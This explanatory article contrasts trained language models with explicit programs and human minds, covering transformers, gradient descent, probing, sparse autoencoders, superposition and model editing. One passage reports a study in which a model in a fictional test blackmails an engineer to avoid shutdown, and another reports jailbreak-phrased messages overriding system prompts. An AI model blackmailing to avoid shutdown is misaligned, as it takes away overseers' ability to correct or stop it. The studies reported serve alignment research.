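# How learned AI systems differ from explicit programs and human minds in internal structure

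## What is being compared: programs, trained networks and minds

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are artificial neural networks. They produce their output through long chains of simple arithmetic that use billions of stored numbers. Engineers write the code that carries out the arithmetic, but an automatic training process sets the numbers. Almost everything a user would recognise as the model's ability, from grammar to geography, depends on these numbers. Someone with full access can print them all and still be unable to say how the model arrives at an answer.

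People tend to expect a language model to contain rules like other software because it runs on a computer, or to think it may have something like a human mind because it holds conversations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have taken some methods from the reverse engineering of software and others from neuroscience. How far either comparison holds depends on the internal structure of programs, networks and minds.

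### What a reader finds in an explicit program

An explicit program is a procedure that people have written out as instructions. This one, in the programming language Python, completes sentences about athletes:

```
sports = {"Michael Jordan": "basketball",
          "Serena Williams": "tennis"}

def answer(prompt):
    for name in sports:
        if name in prompt:
            return sports[name]
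    return "unknown"
```

Here `sports` is a variable, a named store that holds a small table. `answer` is a function, a named block of steps that the rest of a program can call. The line beginning with `for` is a loop, which goes through the names in the table one by one. The line beginning with `if` is a branch, which means the line below it runs only if the name occurs in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the program finds the table's first name in the prompt, returns "basketball" and stops. A programmer can have the computer record a trace, a list of the lines that ran, and will see that the last line did not run. The programmer can also easily predict what an edit will do. Changing "tennis" to "golf" alters the answers about Serena Williams but not those about Jordan.

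Real software runs to millions of lines, more than anyone keeps in mind. But someone with inside knowledge can usually work out what a conventional system is doing, as David Bau, a computer scientist who spent 20 years as a software engineer, explained in Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* For example, if a website drops in Google's search rankings, somebody at Google will have a good idea why. Bau said that "there is no such understanding" of current AI systems, even among the people who build them.

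### One prompt through a transformer

The transformer, the network design used in most current language models, can complete the same sentence about Jordan without a table that a reader could identify.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, might become six tokens, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a common scheme in which the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of that position's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

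Each layer then makes two additions. If *h* stands for the residual stream as it enters the layer, the steps are:

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + Neurons(*h*′)

Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the earlier layers have contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this view central to interpretability, since it lets researchers break a computation into contributions from separate parts. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step called normalisation.)

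Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses its weights to compute three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "of", the last word in the sentence, a head compares the query there with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score, the dot product of the query and key divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The head mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by another set of weights and adds it to the residual stream at "of". If most of the share falls on "Jordan", the vector at "of" now carries information from the name.

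The neuron layer, which papers usually call an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position by itself. It computes

Neurons(*h*) = W₂ σ(W₁*h* + b₁) + b₂

where the W's and b's are weights. W₁ spreads the vector over a larger number of neurons, each of which outputs a single number. The function σ bends those outputs (in the original transformer it replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ converts them back into a vector of the right length for the residual stream.

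*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced how information flows through these steps on prompts that name a subject and a relation, like the one about Jordan, by intervening on the attention links between positions. Early neuron layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject, and attention heads usually extract the attribute that fits. On the Jordan prompt, that would mean facts about the man accumulate at "Jordan", information about the relation (playing a sport) reaches "of", and a later attention layer combines the two.

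After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix of weights, the unembedding. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "basketball" gets a high probability. That completes one forward pass. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and makes another pass.

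In the standard design, a network performs the same multiplications in the same order whether the prompt is about athletes or tax law. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from a trace of which lines ran, though such a trace was useful for the small Python program. Karpathy's *microgpt* contains everything needed to train and run a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python. Those lines are an explicit program, and a reader can follow every one of them without learning anything about what a particular model will output.

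### Weights and activations

The forward pass uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are temporary values that the model computes for one input, including the vectors in the residual stream, the attention shares and the outputs of neurons. For example, the model stores what it has learned about Michael Jordan in its weights, which are the same for every prompt, but it represents the fact that the current sentence is about him only in its activations.

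Researchers with access to a model can read both its weights and its activations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". Researchers can also edit a weight, which affects every later prompt, or an activation, which affects only a single run.

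Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares a trained neural network to a compiled computer program. Before a program runs, a compiler usually translates it into binary code and may strip out the names its programmers chose. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) likens a network's weights to this binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the computer's memory. Someone reverse engineering a binary must first work out which parts of memory hold which quantities, because a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y stand for. Olah argues that anyone interpreting a network must do the same with its activations. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah acknowledges one difference, which is that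 a network's weights, unlike a binary, were never source code.

### Marr's three levels

The usual framework for describing how a program, a network and a mind are alike comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) held that a full understanding of any information-processing device has three levels, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow (the order of the goods makes no difference, buying nothing costs nothing) define addition. The middle level is how the device represents numbers and what procedure it applies to them. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the hardware that runs the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow exactly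 the same procedure as the register with entirely different hardware.

Two machines can also produce the same result while representing and processing numbers differently. A general-purpose computer typically converts prices into binary, where thirty-seven becomes 100101, adds them in that form and converts the total back. The bill is the same as if the machine had added in decimal, but the digits and the rules for combining them are different. The choice of representation also affects what the machine can easily do next. Marr observed that decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and that the reverse is true of binary.

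Two systems differ in internal structure when they differ at this middle level, in what their internal states stand for or in the steps that lead from one state to the next. Such systems can still give the same answer and run on the same computer. The athlete program and a language model, for example, both produce "basketball".

Researchers have long had to infer the middle level of human minds from behavior. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic experiment in which people responded faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". Psychologists explained the delay by an extra step in memory, in which people went from canary to bird and then from bird to flying. The response times support a claim about the procedure people use, without any observation of neurons.

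Everything inside a trained network can be inspected, but this does not settle what its representations and algorithm are. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls it a trivial application of Marr's levels to say that the vectors are the representations and the forward pass is the algorithm, because this leaves out what the vectors represent and what procedure the forward pass implicitly carries out. The same description would fit any two transformers of the same design, even if only one of them can give the capital of France. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since a neuron is a piece of machinery but may also carry a meaning. Researchers therefore have to work out the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three, through experiments on the network's activations.

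### The interpreter's tools

Probing is the simplest of these experiments. A researcher runs many prompts through the model, records the vectors at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether the athlete in the prompt plays a team sport. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the vectors contain information about that property. A powerful classifier can score well by finding accidental patterns, so careful researchers train it again on randomly assigned labels and report how much worse it does.

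Even a clean result of this kind is a correlation. The probe would score just as well if the vectors carried information about team sports only because it correlates with something else, such as an athlete's nationality, or if later layers never used that information.

Researchers can tell these cases apart with an intervention. They change an activation during a forward pass, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Scientific American reports that Bau's group did this with the Jordan prompt. They recorded the activations that led to "basketball", gave the model the prompt "blah blah blah plays the sport of", and restored some of the recorded activations in various combinations until "basketball" came back. The prompt and the weights stayed the same throughout, so the restored activations must have caused the change in output. This makes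 an intervention stronger evidence than a probe. Ku and colleagues point out a similar difference in neuroscience, where brain scans show which activity accompanies a task, while optogenetics, which controls chosen neurons with light, shows which activity causes a behaviour.

The results of interventions still need careful interpretation. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. A part can therefore matter in normal operation even when removing it changes nothing. Finding one place that affects an answer also does not rule out others. Peter Hase, a computer scientist at Anthropic, found that editing layers that Bau's method had not picked out could also change a model's response.

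For both methods the researcher needs some idea of what to look for. Sparse autoencoders help to supply candidates. These are small additional networks that researchers train on a model's activations, and they rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ z₁*d*₁ + z₂*d*₂ + z₃*d*₃ + …

Almost all of the z's are zero for any given input. In the basic version, training penalises both the error in reconstructing *h* and the total size of the z's. The dictionary has many more entries than the vector has numbers, on the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons (superposition). To find out what an entry stands for, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is most active and look for what they share. The label they give it is a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may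 have no causal role in the model.

Attribution graphs link features into a circuit, a connected set that carries out a computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for the model's neuron layers, made of sparse features. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output, and prune the weak links. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for giving each word's first letter, and meet in features that promote "DAG".

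The replacement is only an approximation. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues trained picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To graph a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. They also hold the attention shares fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because of these limits, they treat each graph as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or swapping the features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

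## Why a trained network has no rules to read line by line

Researchers need experiments to recover a network's algorithm because nobody wrote it down. The weights come from gradient descent, which starts with arbitrary numbers and changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. A reader can carry out this procedure by hand when there is only one weight.

### Gradient descent with one weight

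Suppose the whole model is

output = *w* × input

and the weight *w* starts at 1. The training data consist of one example, with an input of 2 and a correct output, or target, of 6. The model outputs 2, which is 4 too low. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, here 16.

To decide which way to move *w*, the training code calculates the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as *w* increases:

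gradient = 2 × input × (output − target) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The minus sign means that the error falls as *w* rises. The code therefore moves *w* up, by a small multiple of the gradient that the engineers choose in advance. If the multiple is 0.05,

new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6 and the error is 5.76. At the next step the gradient is −9.6, which takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, so after ten steps *w* is about 2.99.

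The finished model multiplies by three, although nobody wrote "multiply by three" in the training code. The engineers wrote the form of the model, the measure of error, the example and the step size. Training reached a multiplier of 3 because the error is zero at that value.

The training example fits rules other than multiplication by three. Adding four also turns 2 into 6, but the model could not learn that rule because it could only multiply. With a second weight, so that output = *w* × input + *b*, many pairs of weights fit the example perfectly. Starting from *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, gradient descent ends at *w* = 2.6 and *b* = 0.8. If both weights start at 0, it ends at *w* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.2. Both models turn 2 into 6, but for an input of 10 they output 26.8 and 25.2. Their outputs for inputs other than the training example depend on starting weights that had nothing to do with the task.

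### From one weight to billions

Language models learn in the same way, with billions or trillions of weights. As Quanta Magazine describes it, engineers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and have the model predict the next word of a text, trillions of times. The error is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate a separate gradient for every weight, and the training code then adjusts each weight slightly.

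The right nudge for one weight depends on the current values of the others, as it did for *w* and *b*. There is thus no separate reason for each weight that an engineer could write beside it, as programmers write comments beside lines of code. The engineers' decisions are at a different level:

| What engineers write or choose | What they leave to training |
|---|---|
| The architecture: how many layers, heads and neurons, and how they connect | What a particular head or neuron responds to |
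| The loss: the measure of error | The method by which the network reduces the error |
| The data: which texts to collect, filter out or repeat | Which facts and patterns the weights retain, and where |
| The training code: step size, order of the data, random starting values | The final value of each weight |

Engineers also cannot list in advance everything the model will be able to do. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* compares the model to a machine made of cogs and levers. People adjust the machine until it gives off the right exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it has also learned to drive. Language models similarly learned to produce grammatical sentences as a by-product of predicting words. Trott notes that researchers have hypotheses about why such abilities appear but no thorough account of which ones to expect.

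### Does a language model follow its programming?

The word "follow" has several meanings in the common argument that a language model is software and must therefore follow its programming. A pocket calculator executes its instructions exactly. A falling stone behaves as Newton's laws describe, without containing any statement of them. A clerk who looks up a tax rate in a printed table consults a stored rule. The small program that named athletes' sports did all three, since the computer executed its lines, its answers matched the rule its author had in mind, and it looked up each name in a table. The three usually occur together in ordinary software, so people rarely need to distinguish them.

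Petricek (2020) observes in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* that a trained network and an ordinary program look much the same while they run, because in both cases a machine carries out a long sequence of instructions. The differences appear when people try to build, understand or verify them. When a chatbot invents a court case, the computer has still performed every multiplication as the engineers' code specifies, and that code contains no instruction about court cases.

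Researchers have to measure whether a network behaves as a rule describes, and the result is usually a percentage. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simple rules about their replies, such as writing in the past tense or in JSON, a format for structured data. When nothing in the prompt opposed the rule, every model complied at least 94 per cent of the time. That is good performance for a network, but an explicit program that printed invalid JSON in one run out of twenty would have a bug.

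Correct behaviour does not show whether a network has stored a rule and consults it. A network that correctly adds any two numbers below 100 might have memorised ten thousand sums or learned a general procedure. In the one-weight model, the rule can be read directly from the weight, which is 3. In a large network, researchers have to test by experiment whether there is a rule, one ability at a time. A language model follows its programming in the sense that it carries out the arithmetic specified by its code, but knowing this is almost no help in predicting what it will write.

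### Written instructions as influences

Language models do receive rules in plain words. A developer who builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's messages and might include "Reply only in JSON". The model processes this instruction like any other text rather than executing it as code. Attention carries information from the instruction to later positions, where it affects the choice of the next token. A standard forward pass has no separate step that checks the reply against the instruction.

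The rest of a prompt can outweigh a rule written in it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules and put one rule of each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority. Llama-3.1-8B followed it in 10 per cent of conflicts, and other models did so in up to 96 per cent. Tone also affected the results. When the user's message was phrased like a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions, two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2 per cent of the time. A more authoritative system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 percentage points. The researchers scored the replies with ordinary code, which gives the same reply the same score regardless of the prompt's tone.

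A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before Llama-3.1-8B had written anything, predicted with 97 per cent accuracy which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow. A classifier given only the combination of rules and styles in the prompt reached 80 per cent. On four of the conflicts, adding a suitable vector to the residual stream raised compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent, but the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16 per cent. The experiments used small models and rules about style and format, and conflicts over safety may work differently.

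*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites some studies in which explicit priorities made models more consistent, and others in which instructions weakened over long conversations or gave different results when reordered. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reviews benchmarks in which models complied less as prompts grew longer and instructions more complex.

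AI companies also publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is written mainly for people. Models can depart from it because training cannot cover every situation, or because a model gave the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to wrong outputs elsewhere. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover.

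Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for the model itself, but it too affects the model's behaviour through training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on them much as it had first learned from ordinary text. They then tested it in a fictional scenario where an AI agent can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. They also considered whether a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, and found that models that remembered it better also tended to behave better.

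Explicit rules do operate in the software around a model. OpenAI notes that its users deal with a larger product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement. If a developer writes a filter that blocks every reply containing a sixteen-digit number, it will block all of them, however politely a user asks. Similarly, a model that uses a calculator only writes a request for a calculation. Ordinary code picks up the request, runs the calculation and adds the result to the prompt. (Some filters are themselves trained networks, and then the only explicit rule may be the score at which they block a reply.)

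### Correcting a mistake

A programmer can correct the athlete program by changing one word in its table. A language model has no such word to change, but its developers can train it further or use model editing, which alters selected weights directly.

Training a model further on examples of good behaviour can have surprisingly little effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines to misbehave, in scenarios very similar to their tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training can also affect more than its target. TechSpot describes a case in which training that targeted one undesirable behaviour strengthened internal activity linked to several.

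Model editing aims to be more precise. ROME, a well-known method, treats part of a neuron layer as a kind of lookup table. A vector *k*, which stands for the subject of a fact, serves as the key. Multiplying it by the weight matrix *W* retrieves a vector that carries information about the subject. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write the edit as an addition to *W*:

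Δ = (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

where *v* is the vector the editor wants the key to retrieve. Multiplying it out shows that (*W* + Δ)*k* is exactly *v*. But the same weights also serve every other subject. For a subject with key *k*′, the retrieved vector changes by

Δ*k*′ = (*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*k*′) / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

If the two keys overlap so that the last fraction is 0.3, the other subject receives 30 per cent of the edit.

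A later method, AlphaEdit, removes the part of each change that would affect a sample of facts the editor wants to keep. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed that this works well for a while. After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B preferred the new answer to the old one for 99 per cent of the edited facts, up from 8 per cent. Its score on neighbouring facts, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89 to 69 per cent. Performance deteriorated at around 5,000 edits, and by 10,000 the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1. The model had also become much worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, although all the edits were to facts. Other models deteriorated less, but AlphaEdit largely failed from the start on two newer designs.

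*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the edited model writes an answer and another model judges it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edited with AlphaEdit, got 69 per cent of the edited facts right, but about 9 per cent of the questions that depend on an edited fact indirectly, such as those that reverse a relation. An edit can disturb unrelated facts and still fail to change conclusions that depend on the edited one. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often returned to the old fact.

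They hypothesize that edits do damage through directions in which a layer's activations normally vary very little. If the usual variation along a direction is 0.01, an edit that shifts activations by 0.05 is five times as large, and later layers may pass on the distortion. In their tests, the best results came from a simple system that leaves the weights alone, looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt. On a reasoning model, it got 90 per cent of a series of edited facts right, compared with 46 per cent for AlphaEdit, though it makes each answer slower.

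Better editing methods may reduce these side effects. With the method in *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Another problem would remain even if an edit did no damage. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that many different models fit the same edit, much as many pairs of *w* and *b* turn 2 into 6. The corrected fact does not determine how the model will answer less closely related questions. Those answers depend on the editing algorithm, in ways that researchers understand poorly.

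### "Grown, not built"

Some researchers describe AI systems as grown rather than built. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared them in Quanta Magazine to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works. IT Brief Australia attributes a more exact version to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people craft the technology that grows the AI. In other words, people engineer the training process. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models develop during training, suggested in a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine that some structures that look important in a trained model may be vestigial, meaning that the model no longer uses them.

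Trott has used the comparison but has mixed feelings about it. It quickly conveys that people can create something they do not fully understand, but it leaves out what they do not understand and why. Engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but they often do not know why it learns to do other things or how it does them.

Developers also have more control than the comparison with growing a plant suggests. They can save a copy of a partly trained network, return to it a month later and train it differently, and they can read every number inside it. A gardener can't do the equivalent with a tomato plant. Developers also choose all of the data used to train the network.

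Others object to describing machines as organisms at all. *Metaphor, Explanation & Anthropomorphism Analysis*, a page on a personal website, compares a language model to a library, which is hard to understand only because of its size. Size does matter, but each book in a library was written by somebody who knew what it was about, just as each line of an ordinary program had an author who could once have explained it. Petricek notes that explaining a single weight would mean going back through the entire learning process. That process is a very long series of small adjustments, made without anybody deciding what the weight was for.

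## How concepts are stored inside a network

Nobody decides what a single weight is for, so nobody decides where a network stores its concepts. In the athlete program, a programmer chose the variable `name` to hold whichever name the loop has reached. Nothing else uses that place in memory in the meantime, and a programmer can print its contents. A language model has no such place reserved for Michael Jordan, France or sarcasm. Researchers have mostly found patterns across many neurons instead, with the same neuron taking part in several patterns. In October 2026, there was a public argument about how tangled these patterns are.

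### Concepts as directions

Suppose a network with two neurons must represent two concepts, sport and France. A programmer would give each concept its own number. The network might instead represent sport by adding 0.6 to the first neuron's output and 0.8 to the second's, and France by adding 0.8 to the first and subtracting 0.6 from the second. On a text about French cooking, the neurons then output 0.8 and −0.6. On a text about French football, both patterns are present, so the neurons output 1.4 and 0.2.

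Neither of those last two numbers means much alone, but together they still contain both concepts. To read one back, multiply each neuron's output by its entry in the concept's pattern and add the results:

sport = 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1

France = 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1

For the text about cooking, the same sums give 0 and 1. On a graph with one axis per neuron, each pattern is an arrow, and the sum measures how far the network's state lies along that arrow. This is why interpretability researchers call concepts directions. Later neurons can easily compute such a sum, because every neuron begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results. A concept that depends on many neurons in this way has a distributed representation.

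According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models generally store concepts as directions in a vector space. *Three Ideas and a Black Box* (Henry, 2026) traces the idea to word2vec, an older system with one fixed vector per word. Its developers took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and got a vector closest to the one for "queen". In a language model, a word's vector depends on the whole passage so far, and the direction for a concept shifts from layer to layer.

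Henry describes a simple way to find such a direction. A researcher writes pairs of passages that differ only in the concept. If the concept is credibility, one passage might cite the 10 to 15 years that vaccine development takes, while the other says it's common sense that development takes years. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at the last token of each, and subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other. In Henry's runs, grammatical concepts such as negation were clearest in early layers and sarcasm in late ones.

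The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets. The credible passage about vaccines also contains numerals, so the vector might partly represent numerals. More varied pairs reduce this problem, and researchers can test what remains by adding the vector to the network's activations.

Some concepts may need more than one direction. A day of the week, for example, could correspond to a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. According to a note in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, this would matter little because most methods could adapt. But the methods do depend on concepts combining by addition, as sport and France did above.

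### Superposition

The arrows for sport and France are at right angles, so either can be read without interference from the other. Two neurons allow only two arrows at right angles to each other, and a layer with 10,000 neurons allows only 10,000. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than this by using arrows that aren't all at right angles.

A network can represent five features in a plane as arrows of equal length that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at a strength of 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. If the network sets every reading below 0.4 to zero, only the active feature's reading remains.

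The scheme fails when the first and third features are active together. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points along the second. The readings are then 0.62 for the second feature and only 0.19 each for the first and third, so the network would wrongly treat the second as active and the other two as inactive.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more will be active together on 81 per cent of inputs. If each is active on one input in ten, the figure is 8 per cent, and for one in a hundred it is 0.1 per cent. Most concepts a language model needs are rare. Few sentences mention Michael Jordan, and hardly any mention both Jordan and tax law.

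Large networks have far more room for features than a plane does. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. The number of directions that fit while every overlap stays below a fixed limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The small overlaps still add up, but they partly cancel because some push a reading up and others push it down. If 100 other features are active at full strength, they typically disturb the reading by about 0.16.

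The experiments that made superposition a central idea come from Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to copy a list of numbers through a bottleneck. In the simplest case the list *x* has five numbers, which stand for five features, and the network has to squeeze them into two and then restore them:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

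ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which lets the network discard small false readings much as the cutoff did above. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they could control how often each feature was zero and how heavily the training penalised errors in it.

When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, it never kept more than two.

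Gradient descent can therefore produce superposition without anyone programming it in. But the experimenters had defined the five features themselves and made them independent, so that no two resembled each other. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and many of its concepts are closely related, which became important in the later dispute.

If a network holds more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because so many are polysemantic.

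Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. In the French football example, both neurons respond to sport and to France, although the network has no more concepts than neurons. They do so because the network stores the concepts at an angle to the neuron axes.

### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. To rewrite an activation vector *h* as a sum of a few dictionary entries, an autoencoder computes how strongly each entry is present:

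*z* = *g*(*W*(*h* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)

Each row of *W* is a detector for one entry, and *g* usually turns negative results into zero.

Training penalises the total of these strengths, so it favours explanations with few entries. In the pentagon, a vector along the second direction equals 1 times the second entry, but it also equals 1.62 times the first entry plus 1.62 times the third. The strengths total 1 in the first explanation and 3.24 in the other, so the autoencoder learns to use the second entry alone. That is usually right, because features occur alone much more often than they coincide. When the first and third features were active together, the explanation with the lower total is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the vector.

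In practice, autoencoders leave out part of the original vector. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer of a model's residual stream made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The damage can look small when researchers report it as a change in loss, the average error in prediction. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss becomes harder to reduce as it falls. Autoencoders have improved since, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the uninterpretable error terms among the method's main drawbacks.

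In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. In feature absorption, a specific entry takes over part of a general one. For example, an entry for words that start with S might not activate on "snake" because the entry for snakes already covers it. Someone who read only the first entry's label would not expect this gap.

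A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders can find plausible features in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several interpretability methods produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are still random, citing experiments by Heap and colleagues (2025) for sparse autoencoders. The paper compares this with a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

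This may be partly because text has its own structure. Even a random network gives the token "Colorado" the same starting vector every time, so a dictionary entry that is active only on "Colorado" will look like a clean feature even though training had no part in it. An interpretable entry is better evidence of learning if the same method finds nothing similar in an untrained copy of the network. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating explanations as statistical estimates with a stated uncertainty and testing them against explicit alternatives.

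### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers needed autoencoders to find small circuits. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has".

They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to that preference, kept the highest-scoring ones and set all the others to their average values. A good circuit has to pass two tests: the preference should remain when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average, and it should disappear when only the neurons in the circuit are set to theirs. With the best scoring method, about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. A circuit made of autoencoder features needed about the same number of units.

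Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because many researchers had measured a neuron layer's output after the matrix W₂ had mixed the individual neurons' outputs together. Switching to the neurons' own outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the function σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to align its features with individual neurons.

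The measure counts how many units one behaviour requires. A circuit of 200 neurons could pass both tests even if nobody could describe what any of them does.

### The cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that neurons are tangled. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that researchers misread the best-known examples.

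Under the new interpretation, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. Gao Yunyi (2026) explains in *推翻一切！*, a summary in the Chinese press, that pointed fox faces, flames and the wedge-shaped fronts of cars all raise its output, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it. The mistake arose partly because researchers used to study such neurons by having a program adjust an image until the neuron's output was as high as possible. The network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real photographs and looked at what made the output most negative.

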